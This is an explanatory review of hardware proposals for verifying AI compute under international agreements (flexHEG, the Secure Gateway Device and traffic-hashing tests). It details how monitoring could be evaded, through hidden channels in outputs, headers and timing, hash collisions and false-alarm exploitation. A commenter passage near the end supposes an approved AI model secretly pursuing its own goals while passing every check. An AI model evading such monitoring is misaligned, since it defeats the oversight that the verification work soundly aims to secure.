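| Version | Where the monitoring runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | on the AI chip or its circuit board | best access to data, and hard to remove | needs the chip maker's help and can't be added to existing chips |
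| Retrofitted | on an added or replacement component | other companies can build it for several makes of chip | easier to detach or deceive |
| Firmware only | on processors already in the hardware | quick to install | relies on closed designs and existing security |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a retrofit. It connects the AI chips to the rest of the cluster, and some operators already replace it with their own. But only part of the traffic passes through it. In NVIDIA's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. The enclosure might then have to hold the whole rack, and the guarantee processor would have to treat the rack as one large chip.

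An interlock placed closer to the AI chip has to handle more data. On an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the connection to the rest of the server would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting NVLink would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's main memory about 11%.

### How a log becomes evidence

The simplest form of logging follows an earlier proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit:

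1. At random moments, the guarantee processor takes a snapshot of the AI chip's memory, which holds the model's weights and intermediate results.
2. It hashes the snapshot and stores the hash securely in the hardware. The developer keeps the full snapshot.
3. At an audit, the developer hands over the snapshots, with the code and input data that explain how each led to the next.
4. The auditor checks the snapshots against the stored hashes and can rerun some of the work in between.

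The stored hashes serve as commitments. Because the developer also supplies the full snapshots, the auditor can allow for small rounding differences in the rerun.

Petrie and Aarne describe how the guarantee processor signs certificates, but they don't specify that it also signs the snapshot hashes. An auditor who can't read the hashes directly from the device would need them to be signed, because the developer could otherwise supply a false list.

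These audits would reveal the developer's secrets and take skilled engineers a lot of time. Petrie and Aarne would eventually like the guarantee processor to do the checking itself. The developer's software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, as it happened. The guarantee processor would recompute a random portion of the results, check the list of operations against the rules, and sign only the conclusion. Ideally, it would have about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 main processing units.

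At 10 kilobytes per second from each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the list of operations every second, so the devices would have to divide up the checking. Petrie and Aarne say this approach needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

### Counting operations without counting them twice

Some checks, such as counting the arithmetic operations behind a result, need much less data. Regulators use this count as a rough indication of a model's capabilities. It could also reveal that a developer claiming to use 80% of a data center's computing to serve customers is using all of it for one training run.

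Adding up the operations can count some of them twice, because chips send data back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each interlock to keep a separate count for every chip and attach the whole list to any data it sends. The receiving interlock compares the lists and keeps the higher number for each chip. Adding a third chip, C, to their example shows how this works:

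| Event | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | empty | empty |
| A sends data to B, which performs 1,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | empty |
| B sends its result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | empty |
| A performs 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | empty |
| A sends data to C, which performs 700 | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 700 |

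C's result therefore depends on 4,200 operations. B still has the old number for A, but that number is correct for B's data, because A's later work can't have affected that data.

For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The list would add 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer but triple the size of a 15-megabyte one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarize the counts for a group.

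A developer might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the interlock would add a hash of all outside data to its list, and an auditor could later confirm having inspected that data. Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be at least three months old, which a hash in a public blockchain could prove. If the chips stopped each run at 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and 30 months.)

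The count can still miss some of the computing behind a model when no chip passes on the results, as with failed attempts to generate training examples. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a developer could train several models separately, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system.

The scheme also assumes that the interlock can determine how many operations its own chip has performed. The chip's performance counters could supply the number, but then the verifier has to trust the chip. Power use gives a more independent but less precise estimate.

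### An enclosure that can withstand a state

If flexHEG only has to verify past work, the enclosure needs to show whether anyone has opened it. Seals and cameras like those used in nuclear inspections might be enough. Enforcing rules on future work is harder, because a state could openly abandon an agreement and cut out the guarantee processor. The enclosure would have to disable the AI chip before anyone could do that.

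One way to detect a break-in is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. The enclosure could then disable the chip by discharging large capacitors into it or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Another design derives the signing key from the mesh itself, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

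AI chips are hard to seal because they run hot and fail often. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Some faults can be fixed without opening the case, but an enclosure that has to stay closed would need spare chips inside.

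Some commercial enclosures already offer strong protection. As of April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. A less mature method detects tampering by monitoring how radio waves behave inside the case, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

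Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they can't estimate how much this would cost per device. That cost matters most for large-scale cheating, since a secret training run might require thousands of compromised chips, while an attacker stealing a model's weights may need to open only one enclosure.

A state that helps design the enclosure could deliberately make it vulnerable, for example to a particular kind of laser attack. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest an open design process in which experts from each side have to justify every choice. If the sides can't cooperate, each could build its own guarantee processor and its own enclosure, with one enclosure inside the other. The device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. This protects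 against a processor that secretly approves forbidden work, but it also lets either side shut down the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

Even with an open design, someone must still check what the factory made. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test a random sample of about one device in 1,000. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

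### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor needs updates to fix bugs and keep up with changes in AI, but whoever controls the updates can change the rules it enforces. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device store the public keys of n parties and accept new firmware only if at least k of them have signed it. If the parties were five states and four had to sign, no state could change the rules or block a change alone, but any two together could block a change.

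Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto. Without one, other states could, for example, vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The basic scheme therefore requires every approver's signature. The approvers would probably be a small group of major states or blocs. The drawback is that the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

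If the devices only prove claims, owners can install updates when they choose, because each certificate shows which rules it covers. If the devices enforce rules, owners need a deadline for installing updates. Each version of the rules might expire after three months, and a chip without a newer version would then stop working. A smaller group of approvers could extend the current version, so that one approver couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign a new one.

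If that group is too small, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centers. Chips could attest to which version of the rules they run, but the state might claim to have lost some chips.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing could be abused, but argue that flexHEG doesn't have to enforce anything. A device that only proves claims gives governments no new power to stop a computation, and its owner knows what it is proving and can refuse. If states do want enforcement, requiring several of them to approve each rule would make it harder for any one state to pursue its own political goals. The devices could also permanently allow some small-scale computing, although a mistake in that permission would then be hard to fix.

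Limiting the devices to proving claims is probably the better protection, but Petrie and colleagues concede that a government could still force owners to provide the proofs. Requiring several states to agree protects those states from one another more than it protects their citizens, who may oppose a rule that all the governments want.

Enforcement could also give one state a dangerous advantage. If an approver secretly found a way around the rules, it could veto any update that would close the loophole, while everyone else's chips still followed the rules. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on proof alone would probably be more stable. If one side broke it, the other could respond as soon as it found out.

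### Time, cost and existing chips

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips | 2–10 |
| Study existing network cards and design an open guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Create a language for declaring operations, with tools to check them | about 24 |
| Write automatic checks for basic and more advanced rules | 14 or more |

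The total is roughly 52 to 92 person-years, possibly more, and the reports suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. This doesn't include combining the results into a working system. The greatest uncertainty is how easily flexHEG would fit into current hardware and frontier training. If integration went smoothly, deployment could begin within two to four years, or between 2027 and 2029 for a project that started when the reports appeared.

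Building flexHEG into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work, or longer if companies buy new chips more slowly than they have recently. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for a wave of data center construction.

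They make a rough guess at how much extra cost would be acceptable: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level support. They don't estimate the cost of each device. Aarne and Petrie argue that duplicate components from rival blocs would be affordable even if they raised the overhead from 5% to 10%. For a $10 billion data center, that increase would be $500 million.

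The proposal also has to deal with chips that have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records, inspections to stop anyone from secretly building large clusters with these chips, and a recall to retrofit some of them. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would likely notice if a state or large company used many of them. They admit that a census could hardly prove that no government has a secret data center. At known data centers, monitoring traffic from outside the chips could begin without waiting for new hardware, but it would reveal less about the work inside each chip.

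## The Secure Gateway Device: logging all traffic in and out of a data center

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the Secure Gateway Device, which would monitor traffic outside the AI chips. It would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world, hash the data passing through, and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover would keep the data and have to produce any part the verifier challenged. The device is so far only a design.

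The Secure Gateway Device is meant to keep the results of an undeclared job from leaving the data center unrecorded, which would remove much of the reason for running the job. It wouldn't stop a prover from running one.

### One request and its answer

When a customer sends a question to a language model, the question travels in packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds a piece of the question, and headers, which hold addresses, sequence numbers and other delivery information. The packets arrive encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data center decrypts them. The Secure Gateway Device sits just behind this gateway, so it handles the question in readable form before the packets go on to a server. The answer takes the same route in reverse.

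Senders can hide messages in header fields whose values they choose freely, such as the number at which a connection starts counting its data. A hash of the payload would not reveal these messages, so the device overwrites the fields. It sets unused padding to zero and gives the other fields random values, because predictable ones would make it easier for outsiders to hijack a connection.

To keep the connection working, the device has to remember what it changed. If a server starts its sequence numbers at 5,000 and the device changes this to 72,000, the device must add 67,000 to every later sequence number from that server and subtract 67,000 from the acknowledgments that come back. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. Engineers call a component that rewrites traffic this way an active warden.

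A sender can also encode a message in the gaps between packets, so the device buffers packets (for 10 milliseconds, for instance) and releases them on a fixed schedule.

A separate processor hashes the payloads of a fixed number of packets together and sends the result to the verifier over its own optical fiber. Both sides record when each hash arrives. If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the processor hashes the ciphertext and the prover stores the keys so an auditor can decrypt the traffic later.

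### How each side checks the other's hardware

The hash processor belongs to the verifier but handles everything the customers send and receive, so the prover needs to know that only hashes come out of it. Cankaya and colleagues put a passive splitter on the fiber that carries the hashes. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together so that part of the light goes each way. One branch leads to the verifier and the other to the prover, which can compute the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the prover from interfering with the verifier's branch.

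A malicious hash processor might still hide a message in the timing or optical properties of a correct signal. To prevent this, a component that the prover controls receives the hashes and retransmits them as a new signal on its own schedule. Another splitter returns a copy of that component's output to the hash processor, which compares the two so that the verifier knows the hashes weren't altered.

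| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | verifier | the prover computes the hashes again |
| Component that re-sends the hashes | prover | the verifier compares the hashes before and after |
| Random number generators, one for each side | each side relies on its own | each side commits to its number before seeing the other's |
| Active warden | neither side has to trust it | both compare its output with the agreed random values |
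| Splitters and isolators | both | physical inspection |

The splitters and isolators contain no reprogrammable logic. In a later working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests making them easy to swap so that an inspector can remove one without notice and take it to a laboratory.

With this arrangement, the two sides don't have to trust the same processor, but each still needs processors of its own that it can trust. If the verifier's chip maker had built a leak into the hash processor, the prover would see the extra data. The cross-check is much weaker against a prover that tampers with the hash processor to make it hash false traffic, because the prover itself compares the hashes with the traffic. The processor would stay in the prover's building and, if it were an FPGA, would need protection against the bitstream flaws that defeated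 earlier FPGA anchors. Cankaya relies mainly on guards, cameras and random inspections to prevent such tampering.

### Flipping a coin together

The random values in the headers must come from a source that neither side controls, since whoever picked them could use them to send a message. Cankaya and colleagues have each side supply its own random number generator.

Suppose the prover's generator produces 1011 and the verifier's produces 0110. Each side sends the other a commitment to its number, and after both commitments have arrived, they reveal the numbers. They combine them with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, to get 1101. Neither side could control the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the generators is random. In practice, the numbers must be much longer so that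 nobody can guess them from the commitments. A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice.

The generators prepare these random values in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them, and the warden uses them in strict order. Both sides know which value comes next and can check through a splitter that the warden used it.

### Commit and challenge

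Each hash is a commitment to the data that produced it. The verifier learns nothing useful from a hash until it challenges that hash, and the prover must then show the data.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). One customer's answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70.

| Hash | Packets | What the prover must be able to reproduce |
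|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1–150 | all of the first answer and tokens 1–30 of the second |
| h2 | 151–300 | tokens 31–70 of the second answer, then later answers |

If the verifier challenges h1, the prover sends both questions and both answers to a secure facility. The facility runs the declared model on the questions, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the result matches h1, the declared model could have produced exactly the data that left the building. If the prover has lost the data or can't reproduce it, the prover fails the challenge.

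Covering more packets with each hash leaves the verifier fewer hashes to store but gives the facility more to recompute when challenged. With one hash per packet, the verifier would have to store an enormous number of hashes. If one hash covered a month of traffic, answering a single challenge would take a month of computing. The facility has to store much more data than the verifier does, up to about 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs under pessimistic assumptions.

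Hashing packets in very small groups also endangers customers' privacy. If a packet carries one token from a model with a vocabulary of 200,000, that token has only 200,000 possible values. When the rest of the packet is predictable, the verifier can hash every possibility and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend sending at least 10 tokens per packet or hashing many packets together.

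They also argue that after enough successful challenges, the verifier can be confident that the data center had no time or spare chips for hidden work. This holds only if the declared work would have kept the chips busy. If a data center can produce 200 million tokens per second but the log accounts for only 120 million, every challenge could succeed while 40% of the capacity remained unexplained.

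### How many records to check

Replaying every record would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is undeclared or false, and the verifier checks n of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The same formula applies to inspecting a batch of chips, but unlike checking a record, inspecting a chip destroys it.

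In an example that Cankaya and colleagues added in a June revision, one record in 1,000 is false. A random check misses the false records with probability 0.999, so 3,200 checks all miss them with probability 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The verifier therefore has a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. This chance is practically the same whether the log has a million records or a trillion.

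| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A verifier can spread the checks over time. When cheating affects one in 1,000 records, a verifier who checks 100 records a day has a 10% chance of catching it on the first day and a 95% chance within 30 days if the cheating continues.

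The formula assumes that a check always recognizes a false record. If it recognizes only half of them, the chance of detection with 3,200 checks drops from 96% to 80%. More checks also make false alarms more likely. If one honest record in 10,000 fails its check because of a technical fault, an audit of 3,200 records has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. The verifier also has to choose the records after the hashes arrive, since a prover who knew the sample in advance could keep false records out of it.

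### What could still leave unrecorded

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden information could still get through the device after it has rewritten the headers and regularized the timing, since they consider it futile to try to stop every hidden bit. The figures are worst cases for a data center with 200,000 GPUs, all serving customers at full capacity.

| Route | Estimated maximum | Defense |
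|---|---|---|
| Variation in the model's outputs | about 40 Mbit per second | exact replay, or a warden that masks small hardware differences |
| Apparent hardware and software failures | about 1 kbit per day | watch for unusual failure rates, or add artificial failures that outsiders can't tell from real ones |
| Timing and order of packets | no figure after defenses | fix the number and order of packets on each connection |

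At 40 megabits per second, the prover could send out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. If it could exploit only a tenth of the outputs, it would need 23 days, which is still short enough to matter. At one kilobit per day, sending the same model would take about 20 million years, but a kilobit is enough to report whether a secret experiment worked. Cankaya and colleagues consider hidden computing combined with such short messages the main remaining risk once the faster route is closed.

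The 40-megabit estimate assumes that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, or 400 million across all GPUs, and that each token can carry 0.1 hidden bits. The 0.1 figure is the result for one fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in a 2025 study of replay by Rinberg and colleagues. Without replay, a token could carry up to about 17 bits, so even inexact replay removes more than 99% of the capacity. The remaining total is still large because so many tokens leave the data center.

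### Why exact replay matters

The remaining 0.1 bits exist because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can slightly change the result, and a rerun may use a different order. If each sum is rounded to three digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010. Such small differences occasionally change which token the model picks. A verifier that can't reproduce the original order has to accept any output that is close enough, and this tolerance leaves the prover some choice of output.

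The prover would need to record everything that affects the order of the arithmetic. Cankaya lists the GPU model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

Recent evidence is encouraging for inference. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thinking Machines Lab and by Cankaya in which many common inference programs gave identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stayed the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released code for its V4 model that gives the same results at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya has since written an emulator that reproduces a GPU's rounding in ordinary software, so a verifier wouldn't need the same GPU. He demonstrated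 it on Qwen3 4B, a small model, and hasn't optimized it for speed.

These results show that exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. They come mostly from people who want it to work, and a prover trying to cheat would be a harder test. In the comments on the online draft of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one critic objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break exact replay, and that any update might introduce one. The critic argued that this would burden honest and dishonest work alike and push both toward unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference, and that developers want them because they make training more stable. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training.

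Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem and would probably start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods that cover training are ready. This is a significant limitation because many proposed AI agreements would restrict training.

### A simulation, but no prototype

The evidence for the Secure Gateway Device consists of the design, a set of calculations and a simulation written in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Python is slow for this purpose, so we can infer little from this result about how fast dedicated hardware could be. A simulation also can't show how well the device would withstand an attack. Cankaya and colleagues say that the design still needs testing in practice.

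Some parts of the device exist separately. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden that works at 100 gigabits per second, but it relies on one trusted operator and lacks the joint coin flip and optical cross-checks. FPGAs can hash traffic at comparable speeds.

Nobody appears to have published a hardware prototype of the complete device since April. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an earlier note by Cankaya, called for demonstrations and pilots, starting with a retrofit that covers only inference. His later draft says that nobody has yet built an active warden in FPGA logic, and calls it the project most ready for engineers to start. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying network taps for AI verification. Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration would need only one AI server, one FPGA-based gateway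 and one server to check the results.

A prototype would also need a way to handle disagreements between the two sides' processors. The device needs an alarm that neither side can suppress or trigger without consequences, and the draft lists this as an open question.

### Where the log is blind

The log covers only data that crosses the monitored links, so a prover could run undeclared work and keep the results inside the data center. A secretly trained model would be of limited use for a commercial product, because its answers to customers would enter the log and a replay with the declared weights wouldn't reproduce them. But the prover could use the model inside the data center, for instance to do research, and send out only a short conclusion.

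Taps on the data center's internal network could detect some of this work, but they would have to handle far more traffic. Cankaya also suggests memory challenges, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. A machine that had kept some memory free for other work would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and another server's memory in one or two microseconds, so the delay could reveal the fetching. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish the two. Filling the fast memory would also interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the verifier included the storage drives.

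Measurements of a GPU's electric current provide evidence about its workload that doesn't depend on the network. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses such measurements from an NVIDIA H200 to check the GPU's declared workload. This check could complement the log for work whose results never leave the data center, although it would need a sensor on the prover's hardware.

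Data might also leave by an unmonitored route, such as a radio signal, a power line or a drive in someone's pocket. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical security prevents this and don't design that security. In his draft, Cankaya argues that keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. He would prioritize radio and power lines, using filters and deliberate noise. The device also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because customers can type whatever they like.

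Training runs that span several data centers are awkward for the same reason. Someone would have to secure the links between sites, which carry enormous amounts of data over long distances. Asked about this in the comments, Cankaya suggested monitoring each site separately and sampling the fibers between them at random, so that the prover couldn't predict which one the verifier would check. He expects single sites to become large enough that the problem won't arise often.

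An undeclared data center has no gateway and produces no log. One commenter argued that the scheme therefore needs trustworthy chip tracking, since a government working with its own companies could otherwise build a site the verifier didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is very important but left it out of his proposal, describing the solutions as more political than technical.

### A system without trusted execution environments

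Cankaya wrote the draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The draft covers the steps after the Secure Gateway Device, in particular where and how to examine the challenged data. He assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government acting together with all its companies.

He gives three reasons for not relying on trusted execution environments:

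- They depend on a single chain of trust. Rival states are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor can resist foreign governments, or its own.
- Nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.
- New AI hardware takes years to arrive, while a treaty might need monitoring equipment within weeks or months.

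TEE.fail and the flaws in AMD's firmware support Cankaya's caution. But the guards and cameras he wants would also protect a trusted execution environment from someone with an interposer. His argument about vendors is stronger, because guards cannot detect whether a company has signed dishonest firmware or kept a copy of a key. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, instead proposes extending attestation and confidential computing to a whole data center and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. That would use existing technology but require trusting its makers.

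In Cankaya's system, the challenged data stays at the prover's site and goes to an isolated room with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters use different hardware and software from different suppliers, so they are less likely to share a flaw. Splitters send the same data to each cluster, which checks it against the hashes, reruns the work and applies the agreed rules. The room releases a verdict only if all the clusters agree, and a disagreement leads to an investigation.

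This room needs much stricter security than the data center because the verifier's computers inside it handle the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter there. But the room may need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center.

Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, but perhaps neither side trusts them. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple device in charge of each chip. The device sends the chip the inputs but not the answer the prover declared, then compares the chip's answer with the declared one. A compromised chip can't return the declared answer, because it never receives it.

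Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. They let a prover show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. Frontier models are much larger, and Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times the size would need ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

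### False alarms and a different adversary

Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, one who wants to cheat but has too much to lose if caught. Such an adversary holds back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the expected gain, so not every layer of the system has to be unbreakable. If each attempt had only a 30% chance of detection, ten attempts would have a 97% chance of exposing the cheater.

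Deterrence weakens if the prover can blame every failed check on faulty equipment or auditing software, as an operator might with a failed attestation. Cankaya acknowledges this and adds that the agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every anomaly as a violation. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on a procedure for investigating them, but doesn't specify the procedure.

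Commenters thought this gap was more serious than the draft suggests, especially where AI programs would read the sampled records and judge whether someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. Such programs will sometimes flag innocent work. One critic argued that a cheater could succeed without avoiding detection, by keeping its violations about as frequent as the false alarms so that the verifier gets used to dismissing the flags. The objection is weaker for simple rules, such as a list of approved models, because exact replay shows clearly whether a listed model produced an output.

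Another commenter pointed out that both adversaries in the draft are groups of people. An approved AI model might pursue goals of its own while answering ordinary requests. Its traffic would match the hashes and replay correctly, and the threat of consequences might not deter it. The prover's stored data would still contain everything the model sent out, so auditors could re-examine it with better software if they had some idea what to look for.

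## Hashing at 400 gigabits per second: tests and cost estimates

The Secure Gateway Device would have to hash every packet as fast as it arrived, and a Python simulation couldn't show whether that is practical. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* (2026) covers hardware tests of a server and an NVIDIA network processor at 400 gigabits per second, a speed that AI data centers already use between racks.

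### Why small packets are the hard case

A 400-gigabit link moves 50 gigabytes per second. Ethernet sends the data in frames, and smaller frames mean more of them. The smallest is 64 bytes and takes up 84 bytes of the link's capacity, including the gap before the next one. The maximum rate is therefore

400 × 10⁹ ÷ (84 × 8) ≈ 595 million frames per second

If 32 processor cores share the work, each has about 54 nanoseconds per frame, or roughly 200 clock cycles at 3.8 GHz. In that time, the core must collect the frame from the network card, find the payload and hash it. Small frames also make the log much larger if each one gets its own digest (the output of the hash function).

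| Frame size | Frames per second | Time per frame on each of 32 cores | 128-bit digests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 595 million | 54 ns | 823 TB |
| 1,500 bytes | 33 million | 973 ns | 45 TB |
| 9,000 bytes | 5.5 million | 5,800 ns | 7.7 TB |

The link can carry 4,320 terabytes a day, so in the worst case the digests would take up 823 terabytes, almost a fifth as much space as the traffic. Using one digest for every 150 packets, as in the gateway's example, would reduce that to 5.5 terabytes.

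### What the server and the network processor could handle

Amodo Design ran its tests on a Dell server with a 32-core AMD EPYC 9354P processor. It first measured hashing alone, on data already in the server's memory. With two threads on every core, the fastest suitable version of the hash function SipHash exceeded 400 gigabits per second at every input size. The hash function BLAKE3 did so only for inputs above about 4 kilobytes.

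In a harder test with live traffic, a second machine generated frames, and the server received them and hashed their payloads. Amodo Design compared each hash function's speed with the rate at which frames arrived.

| Frame size | Which functions kept up? |
|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | none |
| 512 bytes | none, though the gap was smaller |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash with 48 threads and AES-GMAC with 63, but not BLAKE3 |
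| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC with 16 threads and SipHash with 32, but not BLAKE3 |
| 9,000 bytes | all |

With 64-byte packets, the generator couldn't fill the link, and the server couldn't keep up even with the reduced traffic. With 1,500-byte packets, the server kept up but had little capacity left. A 400-gigabit link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, so recording both could double the load.

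The test traffic was favorable in that Amodo Design varied the packets' addresses so that every core got a share. The network card divides packets among the cores by address, so if all the packets had belonged to one connection, a single core would have received them all. Amodo Design wants to investigate whether real data center traffic is varied enough.

A prover might exploit such limits by sending a burst of tiny frames. A passive tap that falls behind loses frames, which could leave a gap in the log. An active tap can hold back traffic it hasn't hashed yet, so an overload would slow the data center's connection without letting anything through unrecorded.

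The BlueField-3 network processor did worse than the server. Its 16 Arm cores were too slow with every function. It also has special circuits for AES-GCM, the encryption scheme that includes AES-GMAC, but these leveled off at about 162 gigabits per second whatever the frame size. The circuits read each frame from memory and write it back with its digest, so the traffic crosses memory twice.

NVIDIA's advertised AES-GCM speed of 400 gigabits per second applies to a mode that checks packets as they pass through the card. That mode gives software only a pass-or-fail result, and extracting the digest would require copying the whole packet to memory again. Amodo Design concluded that neither way of using the processor was viable.

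The server is fast enough for many kinds of traffic, but installing one on every link would take up a lot of space. Its trusted computing base is also large for a recorder and includes an operating system and a processor with updatable microcode.

### How long a digest has to be

Two different frames can have the same digest by accident, which is called a collision. If a function has N possible digests, the expected number of frames before the first collision is about

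√(πN ÷ 2)

For a 64-bit digest, this is 5.4 billion frames, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in nine seconds. For a 128-bit digest, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁹ frames, which would take about 1,230 years at the same rate. Amodo Design therefore considers 128 bits the minimum.

An accidental collision would do little harm in an ordered log, because the auditor knows the position of the record it challenges. Deliberate collisions are more dangerous, because a prover who can find two frames with the same digest can send one and later show the auditor the other.

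A 128-bit digest may be too short to resist this attack. Even with a perfect unkeyed hash function, finding a collision would take only about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. If one GPU could make 10 billion attempts per second (a figure assumed for illustration), 10,000 GPUs, which a large AI company has, would find one in under three days. A 256-bit digest would make the search infeasible but double the log's size.

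### A secret key that both sides need

SipHash and AES-GMAC, the fastest functions in the tests, need a secret key. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage, because only the verifier's hardware could then produce a valid digest. But in the gateway design of Cankaya and colleagues, the prover would need the key too, because it recomputes every digest to check that the verifier's recorder isn't leaking data.

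Amodo Design doesn't examine this conflict. The following analysis is an inference from how the functions work and not a result of its tests.

AES-GMAC treats a frame as a list of numbers. It multiplies each by a different power of a secret number, adds the results, and masks the total with a value derived from the key and a nonce. A much smaller version, without the mask, shows the problem. For a message of two numbers, x and y, and a secret number h, let

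digest = h²x + hy (mod 101)

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. If h is 7, the message (20, 3) has the digest 92, and so does (61, 19). Someone who doesn't know h and wants to replace 20 with 61 has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right second number. Someone who knows h can calculate it.

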